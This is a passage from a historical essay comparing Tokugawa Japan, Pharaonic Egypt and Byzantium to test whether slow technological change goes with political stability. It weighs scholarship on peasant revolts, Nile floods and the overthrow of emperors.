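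Morillo argues that guns reinforced changes already under way, and both he and Hoffman think peace later brought military invention nearly to a halt. If Morillo is right, Japan's history counts against the premise that new technology causes most political upheaval, because the wars that destroyed its previous political order began without any important new weapon. Morillo goes further and suggests that when new technology spreads rapidly in a premodern society, the society was probably breaking down already. He bases this on very few cases and explicitly excludes modern societies, which he thinks are built to produce constant technological change.

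### The understanding between lords and villagers

Lords and villagers had a bargain similar to the one between the shogun and the lords. Villagers owned thousands of guns and protested often, but they almost never shot at their rulers. According to Enomoto, when they took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals to one another. Lords mostly refrained from shooting too, and by the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade them to fire on villagers who hadn't used guns.

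Both sides had good reasons not to use guns. Protesters usually wanted something limited, such as a lower tax, and gunfire would have turned a negotiation into a rebellion that they were bound to lose. A lord who shot farmers would have lost much of his legitimacy with the rest. He would also have started a small war that he couldn't hide from Edo, and he might have lost his domain as a result. The arrangement resembles the repeated game between a ruler and a lord, except that a stronger third party was ready to punish whoever broke the peace. The lack of progress in weapons may have helped, but both sides would have had strong reasons to hold back even with better guns.

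The main exception was the revolt at Shimabara and on the Amakusa islands, in the far south-west. In December 1637 villagers killed a magistrate after a local man's daughter was tortured. Their lord, Matsukura Katsuie, had taxed them heavily for years to pay for an expensive castle and for displays of wealth on his visits to Edo, so alternate attendance was among the causes. Floods and livestock disease had also reduced their harvests. Many of the villagers were Christians, whose religion the shogunate was suppressing, and samurai who had served an earlier Christian lord joined them.

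The rebels shut themselves up in Hara Castle, a disused fortress above the sea, nominally led by a sixteen-year-old called Amakusa Shirō. Their number is usually put at 37,000, including women and children, but Keith traces that figure to a story a jailed Jesuit overheard from other prisoners, and thinks 25,000 more likely. Accounts of how many matchlocks they had range from about 500 to 1,480. The shogunate brought up nearly 150,000 troops, besieged the castle until the defenders were starving, and killed almost everyone inside.

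The usual restraint probably failed because there was so little to negotiate. A lord could lower a tax, but he couldn't permit a religion that the shogun had outlawed, and people who expected to die for their faith had less to lose by fighting. Keith credits the massacre with deterring any serious challenge for almost 250 years. It must have frightened people, but it seems unlikely that one massacre could have kept the peace for that long. The shogunate also beheaded Matsukura, which gave every other lord a strong reason to settle disputes with his villagers before they revolted.

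### Counting the protests

Unrest in the countryside continued after Shimabara. Steele and colleagues, drawing on records compiled by the historian Aoki Kōji, count 1,787 peasant rebellions of various kinds between 1603 and 1868, 497 of them about taxes. With 267 domains at the end of the period, that is roughly one rebellion per domain every forty years. *Cycles and Repertoires of Popular Contention in Early Modern Japan* (White 1993) uses a broader data set of 7,664 incidents between 1590 and 1877, or about 27 a year. The data set includes social conflict as well as political protest, which probably explains most of the difference.

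Japan had few rebellions by European standards. Keith reports 198 in the whole country between 1590 and 1640, or about four a year. Provence, a single region of France, had 375 between 1596 and 1715, or more than three a year. Historians define rebellion differently, so such comparisons are rough. The contrast in warfare is much harder to attribute to differing definitions. Keith counts four years of warfare in Japan in the seventeenth century and four years of peace in Europe.

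However, protest became more common, peaking during the famines of the 1780s and 1830s and again in 1866. Better record-keeping may explain part of the long rise, but not those peaks. *Ikki*, White's later book on peasant uprisings, linked the forms of conflict to the political and economic system the shoguns had created.

Protest may be a way of bargaining with a regime, so a rising number of protests doesn't necessarily mean that the regime is failing. By the 1860s some villages handed over 15% of their rice in tax and others 70%. Steele and colleagues found lower taxes in domains that had experienced large rebellions, or in which whole villages had temporarily deserted their fields. Where there had been an insurrection, rates were roughly five percent lower than in similar domains. Petitions were not associated with lower taxes, however many there were. These findings are correlations,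 and a lord who was weak for some other reason might have both taxed less and faced more revolts. But if rebellion did win concessions, villagers had a way to improve their position without overthrowing their rulers.

### Slow technology and a changing society

Japan's weapons hardly changed, but its farming improved gradually. In the seventeenth century farmers began cultivating large areas of new land, and the population grew quickly. From around 1700 many farmers threshed their grain with a new comb-like tool, fertilised their fields with dried fish bought from merchants, and consulted printed farming manuals. These changes improved familiar methods, and none was as disruptive as steam power.

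Presses with movable type reached Japan from Korea and Europe in the 1590s, but by the middle of the next century most publishers had gone back to carved wooden blocks. Blocks suited Japanese script and pictures better, and printers could store them and run off more copies later. No ruler was responsible for this change, so we shouldn't assume that a technique was banned because it fell out of use. Publishing still flourished. Vaporis describes woodblock prints and picture board games about the lords' processions, which people bought during a travel boom in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Merchants were inventive too. By 1730 those at Osaka's rice exchange were legally trading contracts that resembled modern futures, which are agreements on a price for later delivery.

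The Japanese also knew about foreign discoveries. The shogun Yoshimune relaxed the restrictions on imported books in 1720, and a field called Dutch learning developed around European works on medicine, astronomy and gunnery. A translated anatomy book appeared in 1774. In 1809 the scholar Satō Nobuhiro designed new types of artillery shell, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan, a military reformer, criticised the coastal defences of Edo. Their proposals had little effect while there was no foreign fleet nearby.

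Even these modest changes shifted wealth between groups. Many lords based land taxes on old surveys, so villagers and the merchants who bought their crops kept much of the gain from better farming. Samurai received fixed stipends in rice, which lost value against other goods for much of the eighteenth century.

Alternate attendance made the problem worse. To cover their costs in Edo, lords had to sell rice for cash, and they borrowed when the cash ran short. The Tosa budget of 1688 shows how early this began. In a later book Vaporis called attendance "without question the single most important institution affecting economic life in Tokugawa Japan". The blogger ahorbinski (2011), in *Book review*, finds his claims for the system hyperbolic, but the system clearly moved a great deal of money from lords to merchants. Many lords covered part of the shortfall by holding back some of their samurai's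 pay. Merchants still officially ranked below samurai, yet many lords depended on them to get through the year. This is a fairly pure case of drift, since nobody had decided to make merchants powerful.

Villages also became more unequal as some families lent money and acquired land while others lost theirs. Enomoto links the growth of a commercial economy to the rising number of landless people in the nineteenth century, some of whom became outlaws with illegal guns. Between 1805 and 1839 the shogunate repeatedly forbade peasants to learn martial arts, including marksmanship. Later, some villages asked for military training to fight the outlaw gangs themselves. The old restraint about using guns on people was weakening, although the guns had changed little.

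The famines of the 1780s and 1830s killed a great many people. In 1837 Ōshio Heihachirō, a former police official in Osaka, led a rising on behalf of the hungry. His followers started fires that burned down a large part of the city, but troops defeated them within a day.

Some of this drift might have been slower if farming had not changed. But the lords' debts came mainly from political obligations and markets, and required no invention. Population growth can't have been the main pressure in the later period either, since Japan had about as many people in the 1840s as in the 1720s.

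### The fall of the shogunate

In July 1853 Commodore Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four American warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate couldn't drive him off. It signed a treaty the following year, and in 1858 it agreed to foreign trade without the emperor's approval, which gave its opponents a cause.

The shogunate now needed strong lords to defend the coast, after two centuries of a policy to keep them weak. In 1853 it asked the daimyo for advice on a decision it would once have made alone, and it lifted the ban on large ships. It couldn't afford to rearm the country by itself, so it let the domains rearm too. It gave up alternate attendance in 1862, according to TheCollector's *How the Sankin-kotai System Used Financial Ruin and Hostages*, and the lords' families went home.

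The shogunate fell soon afterwards, in the change of regime known as the Meiji Restoration. In 1866 it sent an army to punish Chōshū, which by then had imported rifles. Satsuma refused to take part, and Chōshū won. The last shogun formally returned his authority to the emperor in November 1867. The following January, Satsuma, Chōshū and their allies seized control of the court and defeated his troops near Kyoto.

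Historians disagree about how much of this was Perry's doing. E. H. Norman, writing in 1940, emphasised decay at home, with indebted lords and poor, resentful samurai allying with merchants. On this view, foreign pressure brought down a system that was already in deep trouble. Albert Craig, in his 1961 study of Chōshū, found instead that the domain had sound finances and loyal samurai, and could act against the shogunate because its old institutions were still strong. Keith names both internal decay and foreign pressure, as many Japanese did at the time. Morillo lends some support to Craig, because he sees the Tokugawa order as a managed federation whose outlying members had never lost the ability to act independently.

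The timing suggests that the outside shock was necessary. Lords had been in debt for more than 150 years, and no lord took up arms during the famines of the 1780s and 1830s, but the shogunate fell less than fifteen years after Perry arrived. The order of events suggests the same, since the shogunate dismantled its main controls over the lords in response to the foreign threat before the successful revolt. Even the unrest of 1866 had a partly foreign cause, because foreign trade had helped to drive up prices.

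Internal weakness, above all a lack of money, helps to explain why the shogunate coped so badly. Its most dangerous weakness dated from its founding, when Ieyasu left Satsuma and Chōshū intact after 1600. The hostages and the distance from Edo had only contained them. Once the hostages had gone home, the shogunate could not rely even on friendly lords to save it. Tosa's lord, Yamanouchi Yōdō, was committed to the Tokugawa, as Strang (1998) describes in *The Life of Yamanouchi Yodo and his Role in the Overthrow*, yet his domain played an important part in the events that ended their rule. In 1867 Tosa proposed that the shogun hand back his powers, hoping to keep a place for him in a new government.

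The shock was largely technological. Steamships and modern artillery came from countries that had kept inventing while Japan's gunsmiths stayed with the matchlock, so Japan's technological standstill left the shogunate more exposed. If technological progress had run out everywhere, that danger wouldn't have arisen. It is impossible to say whether debt, inequality and hunger would eventually have brought the shogunate down without a foreign threat. Japan remained independent, but by 1876 the new government had abolished the shogunate, the domains and the samurai's stipends.

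## Pharaonic Egypt: long continuity broken by periods of division

The Tokugawa kept Japan at peace for about two and a half centuries. Egypt had kings for roughly three thousand years, and for most of that time its farmers and soldiers changed their techniques even more slowly than Japan's did. Yet the Egyptian state broke apart three times, and no new technology can explain the first breakdown, in the late third millennium BCE.

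### Kingdoms and intermediate periods

Historians divide most of Egyptian history into three "Kingdoms", when one king ruled the whole country, and three "Intermediate Periods", when rivals split it between them. All dates before 664 BCE are approximate.

| Period | Dates (BCE) | Years | Who ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Dynastic Period | 3000–2686 | 314 | Native kings of a united Egypt |
| Old Kingdom | 2686–2160 | 526 | Native kings of a united Egypt |
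| First Intermediate Period | 2160–2055 | 105 | Rival kings, mainly at Heracleopolis and Thebes |
| Middle Kingdom | 2055–1650 | 405 | Native kings of a united Egypt |
| Second Intermediate Period | 1650–1550 | 100 | Hyksos in the north, Egyptians at Thebes, Nubians in the south |
| New Kingdom | 1550–1069 | 481 | Native kings of a united Egypt |
| Third Intermediate Period | 1069–664 | 405 | Mostly divided, with Libyan and Nubian dynasties |
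| Late Period, native dynasties | 664–525, 404–343 | 200 | Native kings of a united Egypt |
| Persian rule | 525–404, 343–332 | 132 | Kings of Persia |
| Macedonian and Ptolemaic rule | 332–30 | 302 | Alexander, his heirs, then the Greek-speaking Ptolemies |

On these dates, native kings ruled a united Egypt for about 1,930 of the 2,970 years before the Roman conquest, or 65% of the time. This estimate is rough. The Middle Kingdom was losing control of the country long before 1650, and if the second breakdown began in 1775, as in some chronologies, the share falls to 61%. Counting the few kings of the Third Intermediate Period who controlled the whole country would raise the share.

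Dates for the Old and Middle Kingdoms have recently become firmer. In *Resolution of the High versus Low debate for Old and Middle Kingdom*, Erdil, Webster and colleagues (2025) combined 160 radiocarbon dates with ancient records of how long kings reigned and ruled out the later of two competing chronologies, which differed by up to a century.

### What lasted and what fell

Egypt was most stable in its institutions. Kings kept much the same titles and regalia for millennia, priests served many of the same gods, and scribes were still carving hieroglyphs in the fourth century CE. Even Persian and Ptolemaic rulers had artists depict them as pharaohs. But behind these forms, how Egypt was governed changed considerably. Near the end of the New Kingdom, for example, the high priests of the god Amun effectively governed the south, although a king still reigned in the north.

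Unified native rule ended five times in those 1,930 years, or about once every 385 years on average. That is a long time for a premodern state to last, but far less than three thousand years.

Ruler security is hard to judge because king lists usually give the length of a reign but not how it ended. Palace conspirators killed Ramesses III around 1155 BCE, and many other murders may have gone unrecorded. Security clearly varied a great deal. The Egyptologist Kim Ryholt counts at least 17 kings in the 14 years from 1663 to 1649 BCE. Civil wars broke the internal peace during the Intermediate Periods. The Kingdoms look much calmer, but we know them mostly from royal inscriptions, whose writers had little reason to mention revolts.

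### How static Egypt was

Egyptian weapons can fairly be called static for more than the first thousand years. Soldiers fought with clubs, axes, daggers, spears, slings and simple bows, and carried shields of wood and hide. Martínez Babón (2001), in *Breve síntesis sobre la introducción de nuevo armamento en Egipto*, finds only one notable change before the Second Intermediate Period, a gradual switch from copper to bronze. The switch began near the end of the First Intermediate Period or early in the Middle Kingdom, too late to have caused the first breakdown.

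He attributes the slow pace to the lack of a powerful foreign enemy, which left kings with little need for professional troops or better arms. Lorge and Totman explain Japan's neglect of guns in much the same way.

Farming techniques changed slowly too. The Nile flooded the fields each summer. Villagers guided the water with banks and channels, then sowed crops in the wet soil after the flood receded. The *shaduf*, a bucket on a counterweighted pole for lifting water, appears in tomb paintings of the New Kingdom. The next important device, a water-lifting wheel called the *saqiya*, is documented only from the mid-third century BCE.

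Iron took even longer to spread. Tutankhamun's tomb, from around 1325 BCE, contained a dagger of meteoric iron, but iron tools didn't become common until about the seventh century BCE. Ironworking was spreading in western Asia when the New Kingdom ended, and it may have weakened Egypt abroad. It is a less plausible cause of the division at home, because the priests and generals who took power in the south had no known advantage in weapons over the king.

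Egypt therefore fits the definition of a technologically static society, apart from a burst of military change between about 1650 and 1450 BCE. Slow change might have lowered the risk of political breakdown throughout, but because technology changed slowly in periods of both unity and division, it can't explain why Egypt was united in 2500 BCE and broke up in 2150 BCE.

### The Hyksos and the chariot

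The burst of military change coincided with the best-known upheaval in Egyptian history. In the seventeenth century BCE, kings of western Asian origin, based at Avaris in the eastern Nile delta, took control of the north. The Egyptians called them "rulers of foreign lands", which Greek writers turned into "Hyksos". In the traditional account, they conquered Egypt with superior weapons, above all the light war chariot and the composite bow, which combines wood, horn and sinew and shoots harder than a plain wooden bow. If this account is right, the Hyksos conquest would be a clear case of new technology destroying an old political order.

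Martínez Babón found no evidence for this. The weapons excavated at Avaris would not have given their owners a clear advantage, and the Hyksos seem to have acquired the horse, the chariot and the better bow only when they already ruled much of the country. (Nobody has found a composite bow among Hyksos remains. He infers that they had it because Egyptian troops were using it soon afterwards.)

It is also not certain that the Hyksos invaded. *Exploratory palynological studies at the Tell el-Daba'a-Avaris archaeological site* describes a gradual settlement of Asian immigrants, the first of whom had already adopted Egyptian ways. Stantis, Kharobi and colleagues (2020), in *Who were the Hyksos?*, treat the Hyksos' rise to power as an open question. Ryholt's 17 kings suggest that the old order was collapsing by itself in any case.

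The end of Hyksos rule fits a technological explanation even less well. By then the Hyksos were better armed, but they lost to Theban kings whose soldiers mostly carried Middle Kingdom weapons. Kamose, one of these kings, made sudden attacks on riverside towns and desert posts, which gave the Hyksos little chance to use their advantage. His successor Ahmose drove them out.

Egyptian troops had chariots by Ahmose's reign, but the new weapons spread through the army mainly after reunification, as his successors conquered cities in Palestine and Syria that had skilled metalworkers. *Hyksos Importations into Egypt* traces the route of the horse and chariot by the foreign words that Egyptians continued to use for them.

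The New Kingdom then made the chariot part of its hierarchy. Colleen Darnell's *Ancient Egyptian Chariots* describes units of fifty and offices such as "master of the horse". Litecky (2021) adds that horses became status symbols for the elite and an emblem of royal power. Chariots needed stables, workshops and trained crews, which a rich central government could provide more easily than a rebel could, so they probably strengthened the restored order more than they threatened it. Martínez Babón, however, thinks historians have exaggerated the role of Egyptian chariots and that infantry always decided battles.

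### Deserts, sea and taxes

Egypt's location is a more obvious explanation for its long periods of unity. It had desert on both sides and sea to the north, and during the Old and Middle Kingdoms no neighbour was strong enough to conquer it. Isolation could have caused both the political stability and the slow change in weapons.

However, the Old Kingdom collapsed while Egypt was still isolated. The New Kingdom was far more exposed, with rivals in Syria and Anatolia, but it lasted 481 years, almost as long as the Old Kingdom and longer than the Middle Kingdom. The loss of isolation seems to matter more in Egypt's later history. From the seventh century BCE, Assyria, Persia, Macedon and Rome could all send large armies to Egypt, and each conquered it.

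The desert may also have helped rulers by keeping people in. According to *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states*, people abandoned settlements on the desert's edge and crowded onto the banks of the Nile as the climate grew drier in the fourth millennium BCE. They were easy to tax there because grain is hard to hide and easy to store, and officials could estimate the harvest from the height of the flood, which they measured with gauges called nilometers.

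Suppose a farmer's harvest in the valley is worth *V*, and he could make a living worth *H* outside it by herding or hunting. He will stay as long as he has at least *H* left after tax, so the king can take at most *V* − *H*. If *V* is 10 sacks of grain and *H* is 4, the king can take 6. If good rains make the land outside the valley greener and raise *H* to 6, the king can take only 4. If the rains are normal, so that *H* is still 4, but the flood fails and *V* falls to 7, he can take 3. A king with less revenue has fewer soldiers and fewer rewards for his supporters, and is easier to overthrow.

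Mayoral and Olsson (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Pharaoh's Cage*. In their model the tax rate is fixed, and revenue falls because people leave. They define "environmental circumscription" as the ratio of conditions in the valley (*V*) to those in its surroundings (*H*). Egypt suits the test because unrelated weather systems drive *V* and *H*. Monsoon rain in Ethiopia feeds the summer flood, while winter rain from the Mediterranean waters the Sinai and the land beyond it.

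The two authors had no rainfall records from the time of the pharaohs, so they estimated monsoon rain from the chemistry of stalagmites in a cave in Oman, and winter rain from stalagmites in a cave near Jerusalem. They divided the years from 2685 to 760 BCE into five-year intervals and scored each for instability. An interval scored 0 if one king ruled throughout (61% of intervals), 1 if a new king took over (21%) and 2 if there was no central rule (18%). The main regressions in the later, published version stop at 1140 BCE because the Jerusalem data become too sparse after that.

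Instability was lowest when floods were moderate and rose when they were very high or very low. It also rose about ten years after wetter weather outside the valley, as one would expect if people needed time to decide to leave. When the floods were extreme, rainfall outside the valley made no detectable difference. The results were similar for changes of dynasty alone, which are more likely than a mere change of king to involve a struggle for power.

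This is fairly good evidence that the weather mattered, but it is less precise than it looks. In the simplest model with a curved relationship, the flood result is significant only at the 10% level. The main measure also counts a king's natural death as instability. The Jerusalem stalagmite gives one reading every 28 years on average, so most of the five-year values are interpolated. The political dates may be wrong too. Erdil and colleagues found that most Middle Kingdom reigns probably began 10 to 15 years earlier than even most versions of the older chronology had put them, which would be an error of two or three intervals. The data include hundreds of intervals, but those without central rule come from just two breakdowns.

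Some of the findings on state strength fit the theory badly. Under the theory, rain outside the valley should have weakened the state, but kings who reigned in wetter times built more pyramids. Mayoral and Olsson suggest that rain made it easier to send expeditions into the desert for stone and minerals. That may be right, but then pyramids are a poor measure of the effect they wanted to test.

The study concerns changes within Egypt, so it can't establish that geography made Egypt more durable than other states. It does cast doubt on the common argument that Egypt was stable because its floods were predictable. Their timing was predictable but their height was not, and good and bad floods tended to come in long runs, so granaries that could cover one poor harvest could hardly cover a decade of them.

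### Failed floods and revolts under the Ptolemies

Records from the Ptolemaic period are much better, but they concern a foreign government, founded by Macedonian conquerors, that many of its subjects resented. The period was also more inventive than the age of the pyramids.

*Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* (Manning, Ludlow and colleagues, 2017) uses volcanic eruptions to study the effect of failed floods. A large eruption puts sulphur into the upper atmosphere, forming a haze that cools the surface and weakens the Ethiopian monsoon, which feeds the Nile flood. Politics can't cause an eruption, so if revolts follow eruptions more often than chance would predict, failed floods are a likely reason.

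They compared eruption dates from polar ice cores with nilometer readings from 622 to 1902 CE. Summer floods averaged 22 cm lower in eruption years, and larger eruptions had larger effects. Papyri describing the flood in 96 of the Ptolemaic years also indicate poorer floods in eruption years.

The political comparison covered 260 years, 16 of which were eruption years, and ten dates when revolts began. Three of the ten revolts began in eruption years, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. Another five began within two years of an eruption. Three of the nine wars between the Ptolemies and their main rival, the Seleucid Empire, ended in eruption years, so failed floods may have caused unrest in Egypt and helped end its foreign wars. In 245 BCE, for instance, Ptolemy III broke off a very successful campaign that had reached Babylon because of a revolt in Egypt. An eruption had occurred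 in 247, and a priestly decree later praised him for importing grain after the Nile flood failed.

The number of matches is very small. A rough calculation gives about a 2% chance of three or more matches by luck. If one of those revolts had begun a year later, there would have been only two matches, and the chance of two or more by luck is about 12%. The ten dates also include two possible dates for the same revolt, although Manning and colleagues report that the result holds whichever they use. They warn against treating the climate as the only cause, and list ethnic tension, heavy taxes and the cost of the army among the conditions that made a bad flood dangerous.

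The largest revolt, which began around Thebes in 207 BCE and lasted about twenty years, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It followed an eruption in 209, but Ptolemy IV had also begun to arm and train Egyptian soldiers in the Greek manner. The Greek historian Polybius thought their success against the Seleucids in 217 gave them the confidence to rebel. This may be the best Egyptian example of a new technique strengthening people who then turned on their rulers. But the technique was new only to the Egyptians, and the dynasty survived for another century and a half after the revolt ended.

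The Ptolemies also used technology to reduce the damage from bad floods. Manning and colleagues list the saqiya, mixed crops of wheat and barley, and grain storage among the methods Egyptians used.

### Divine kingship

Egyptians regarded the king as a god or as the gods' representative, responsible for keeping the world in order. This belief would have made rebellion seem wicked and dangerous. It may also explain why division never became permanent. Ambitious men in the Intermediate Periods usually claimed to be the rightful king of all Egypt, not the founder of a separate country, so a winner could reunite Egypt without inventing a new kind of state.

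Divine kingship therefore explains institutional continuity well, but not state survival. Egyptians believed in it before each breakdown, and it didn't prevent any of them. It could even make a crisis worse, since people who credited the king with the flood could blame him when the flood failed. The Ptolemies seem to have understood this. Of their nine known priestly decrees, which praised the king in religious terms, two date from years of volcanic eruptions and a third from the year after one. Manning and colleagues interpret them as attempts to restore authority in a crisis.

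### The end of the Old Kingdom

In the twenty-sixth century BCE, Khufu could keep 20,000 to 30,000 men at work on his pyramid for at least two decades. Four hundred years later, kings ruled in quick succession at Memphis, the old capital, and provincial governors held much of the power. Historians disagree about whether drought or these governors destroyed the state.

The main argument for drought is its timing. A severe dry period began across much of the Near East and north-east Africa around 2250 or 2200 BCE. Erdil and colleagues date the start of the First Intermediate Period to between 2283 and 2158 BCE, depending on which reign lengths they assume, and the drought began within that range. There is also evidence of hunger. Ankhtifi, a governor in the south, boasted in his tomb that he had fed his people while others starved. *Reconstructing Ancient Egyptian Diet through Bone Elemental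 Analysis Using LIBS*, a study of skeletons from Elephantine on the southern border, indicates that diets there suffered more in the First Intermediate Period than in the Second Intermediate Period.

But Ankhtifi lived after the central state had collapsed, and he had good reason to exaggerate the misery he had saved people from. His inscription is evidence of famine during the breakdown, but the breakdown may have partly caused the famine, since a divided country is worse at moving grain to where people need it. The hunger seen in the skeletons could also have been partly a result of the breakdown. The skeletons also suggest that Egypt could break up without such hunger, because diets at Elephantine in the Second Intermediate Period were close to those of the Middle Kingdom.

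Mayoral and Olsson's stalagmite record also makes the match in timing between drought and collapse less convincing. It indicates extreme droughts around 2500 BCE and in the 2340s, each at about the time of a change of dynasty, but the state stayed united both times. Around 2180 BCE, shortly before the conventional date of the collapse, it indicates unusually high floods. Very high floods also did damage, by breaking banks and channels, but the usual account requires drought. The dates of both the stalagmite and the kings are too uncertain for this evidence to refute the drought theory.

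The governors' rise began well before the dry period. From about the twenty-fourth century BCE, they increasingly lived in their provinces, built their tombs there and passed their offices to their sons. Governors, whom the king had once appointed and moved around, became local lords with their own followers. Pepi II, the last important king of the Old Kingdom, reigned for at least sixty years, and his weak successors depended on alliances with powerful families such as the governors of Coptos. A family of governors from Heracleopolis finally replaced the kings at Memphis.

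This account explains who took power better than it explains the timing. Governors had been gaining independence for two centuries without breaking up the country, and many of them owed their position to the king. Some scholars think the state was already beyond repair when the drought arrived, so the drought only hastened its collapse. Erdil and colleagues reply that drought would still have made the state's problems worse. Most plausibly, the monarchy had survived earlier runs of bad floods because it was strong, and by this time it lacked the grain and authority to survive another.

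On either account, no invention caused the breakdown. The governors had the same copper weapons as the king, and villagers farmed as their ancestors had. This is strong evidence that a technologically static society can collapse from drift, bad weather or both. Around 2055 BCE, after more than a century of division, Mentuhotep II of Thebes reunited the country by force, with an army equipped much like those of the Old Kingdom.

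## Byzantium: a lasting state with insecure rulers

Byzantine writers described in detail how their rulers fell, unlike the compilers of Egypt's king lists. The empire lasted more than a thousand years, with one interruption, but about four in ten of its rulers lost power to their own subjects or relatives.

### From Constantine to the Ottomans

Constantine I became sole ruler of the Roman Empire in 324 and founded a new capital at Constantinople, now Istanbul. From 395 the eastern and western halves had separate emperors. The western half broke up over the following century, and Goths, Vandals and Franks set up kingdoms on its land. In *Byzanz*, the historian Ralph-Johannes Lilie considers the eastern empire unique among early medieval states because all the others on Roman soil were newly founded.

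The empire nearly ended in the seventh century. Persian armies occupied Syria and Egypt, and the emperor Heraclius had only just recovered them when Arab armies took both for good. By 700 the empire had lost well over half its territory. It began to expand again in the ninth century, and in 1025 it stretched from southern Italy to Armenia. Turks overran most of Anatolia after defeating the Byzantines at Manzikert in 1071. In 1204 the soldiers of the Fourth Crusade sacked Constantinople and installed an emperor of their own. Greek governments in exile survived, and the one at Nicaea retook the city in 1261. The restored empire was much smaller and lasted until the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II captured Constantinople in 1453.

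The empire's institutions largely kept their form. There was always an emperor, and courts applied Roman law to the end. But the institutions also changed a great deal, as Greek replaced Latin in government and the senate dwindled into a body of title-holders. In *Erbkaisertum oder Wahlmonarchie?*, a study of the imperial succession, Lilie thinks a Byzantine of the fourteenth or fifteenth century would have been lost in the empire of the fourth to sixth.

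### How reigns ended

*Rulers of Byzantium*, a guide from the Dumbarton Oaks research centre in Washington, gives the fates of the 88 emperors and reigning empresses from the division of the Roman Empire to 1453. It leaves out four empresses who governed only as regents for their sons.

| How the ruler ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural death | 47 |
| Deposed, then exiled or sent to a monastery | 11 |
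| Deposed and mutilated | 7 |
| Deposed, imprisoned and later executed | 3 |
| Deposed, with a later political career | 2 |
| Killed in a military revolt | 6 |
| Murdered, or killed by a mob | 9 |
| Killed in battle by foreigners | 2 |
| Retired | 1 |

Thus 38 of the 88 rulers, or 43%, were overthrown from within the empire. This happened once every 28 years on average, a risk of about 3.6% a year. Foreign armies took the capital twice in the same period, or about 0.2% a year, though two events are too few to measure a rate. By comparison, no Tokugawa shogun was overthrown in a coup.

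Other counts look at how rulers came to power. Lilie finds 94 rulers from 324 onwards, of whom 37 were usurpers, 31 heirs and 26 arrived by other routes. He warns that the total depends on whether one includes men who held the capital only briefly, and whether those who lost the throne and regained it count twice. Davidson (2017), in *'The Glory of Ruling Makes All Things Permissible'*, finds 44 successful usurpations from 306 onwards. He counts anyone who took the title without the previous emperor's permission (or, if that emperor was dead, without the approval of the empress or senate), provided that the institutions of state then recognised him. This broad definition includes many coups within the ruling family. Despite their different rules, both counts work out at one usurpation every 26 to 31 years.

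Mutilation was a way to disqualify a rival without killing him. Rebels cut off Justinian II's nose in 695, but he took the throne back ten years later. Blinding was more reliable and became the usual method.

### The dangerous first years

Two studies have applied survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before a given event, to the reigns of emperors. Joseph Saleh, an engineer, published the first in 2019. He studied the 69 emperors of the unified empire from Augustus to Theodosius I, who died in 395, so most of them ruled before the Byzantine period. He counted 43 violent deaths, defined as murder, suicide or death in battle against foreigners. The risk of violent death was highest at the start of a reign, fell for about a decade, and then rose again.

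Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, objected that under Saleh's model every emperor would eventually die violently if he ruled long enough. They allowed for a group who would never do so, and estimated it at about a quarter of the 69. In their version, the share of emperors who have escaped a violent death after *t* years on the throne is

0.248 + 0.752/(2*t*)^0.382,

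for reigns of between six months and 13 years. This comes to 82% after one year and 49% after ten. Among emperors at risk, the hazard rate is 0.382/*t*, so it falls from 38% a year after one year to under 4% after ten. At 13 years it jumps to more than 50%.

That jump deserves little weight. In Saleh's model, the group whose deaths cluster around the fifteenth year includes only 12% of emperors, or about eight or nine men. When Ramos and colleagues added 106 later emperors, for a total of 175, their best fit needed four turning points. The high early risk is much better supported. Lilie finds the same pattern in Byzantium, where most emperors who lost the throne by force did so within two or three years. But individual emperors may not have become safer over time. If weak rulers fall quickly, those still on the throne after ten years will mostly be the strong ones, and the average risk will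 drop even if nobody's own risk has changed.

Violent death was less common among the later emperors. Ramos and colleagues report that 56.57% of these 106 emperors escaped it, but no whole number out of 106 gives that percentage, while 99 out of the full sample of 175 does. If the figure describes the full sample, about 31% of the later emperors died violently, compared with 62% of those in Saleh's sample. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the eastern empire's geography and stronger administration explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that Byzantines often deposed an emperor without killing him. By the Dumbarton Oaks count, 38 rulers fell to their own side, and 20 of them were deposed but not executed. Most of those 20 count as survivors in a study of violent deaths.

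### Why revolts spared the office

Byzantium never had a law of succession. Emperors usually crowned their eldest son co-emperor. When there was no crowned heir, the army, the senate and the people of Constantinople acclaimed a new ruler, shouting their approval at a public ceremony. Byzantines believed that God chose the emperor, but this gave a ruler little protection, since a successful rebel could say that God had abandoned his predecessor. The historian Hans-Georg Beck concluded that revolution was practically a norm of the constitution.

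Lilie doubts that acclamation ever decided anything. On 1 April 527 the ailing Justin I made his nephew Justinian emperor. Soldiers and officials attended a coronation three days later, but Justinian dated his reign from 1 April. The record of Leo I's coronation in 457 includes the prayers of the senate and the people, although neither was present at the ceremony, which took place on a parade ground outside the walls. These examples are good evidence that the ritual confirmed a choice already made. They are weaker evidence about revolts, in which a rebel had to find real supporters before anyone would crown him.

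Crowning a son was a poor substitute for a succession law. A co-emperor was formally his father's equal and attracted those unhappy with the government, so emperors kept their heirs out of the real work of governing. The heirs then came to the throne young and untrained. Romanos I, a usurper, had ruled almost unchallenged for more than a decade when his sons overthrew him in 944.

Revolts changed the emperor without breaking up the state mainly because rebels had no power base outside it. Unlike a daimyo, a Byzantine general couldn't leave his command to his son. The emperor appointed him temporarily and paid his troops. To keep his army, a rebel general needed the treasury and tax offices in Constantinople. He therefore had good reason to take the capital and keep the imperial office intact, because he would have lost most of that administration by breaking away with a province.

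Usurpers also preserved continuity by marrying into the family they had displaced, or by keeping a child emperor as a junior colleague. Lilie calculates that usurpers with no link to a dynasty lasted 4.5 years on average, compared with 11 years for usurpers in general. Part of the gap may be because men who survived longer had more time to arrange a marriage.

This way of replacing rulers weakened the state. The revolt of Phocas in 602 led to the collapse of the Balkan defences, and Heraclius's revolt against Phocas did the same on the Persian front. Unrest after Heraclius died in 641 helped the Arabs to conquer Egypt. Feuding between the emperor and a rival family contributed to the defeat at Manzikert. Lost wars also caused revolts. Davidson cites the historian Warren Treadgold's finding that rebellions were most likely after serious defeats, when the empire was least able to withstand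 them. In the early eighth century the throne changed hands seven times in 22 years, and the empire almost collapsed. Then Leo III, a general backed by the two largest provincial armies, took power and beat off an Arab siege of the capital.

### A republic with emperors?

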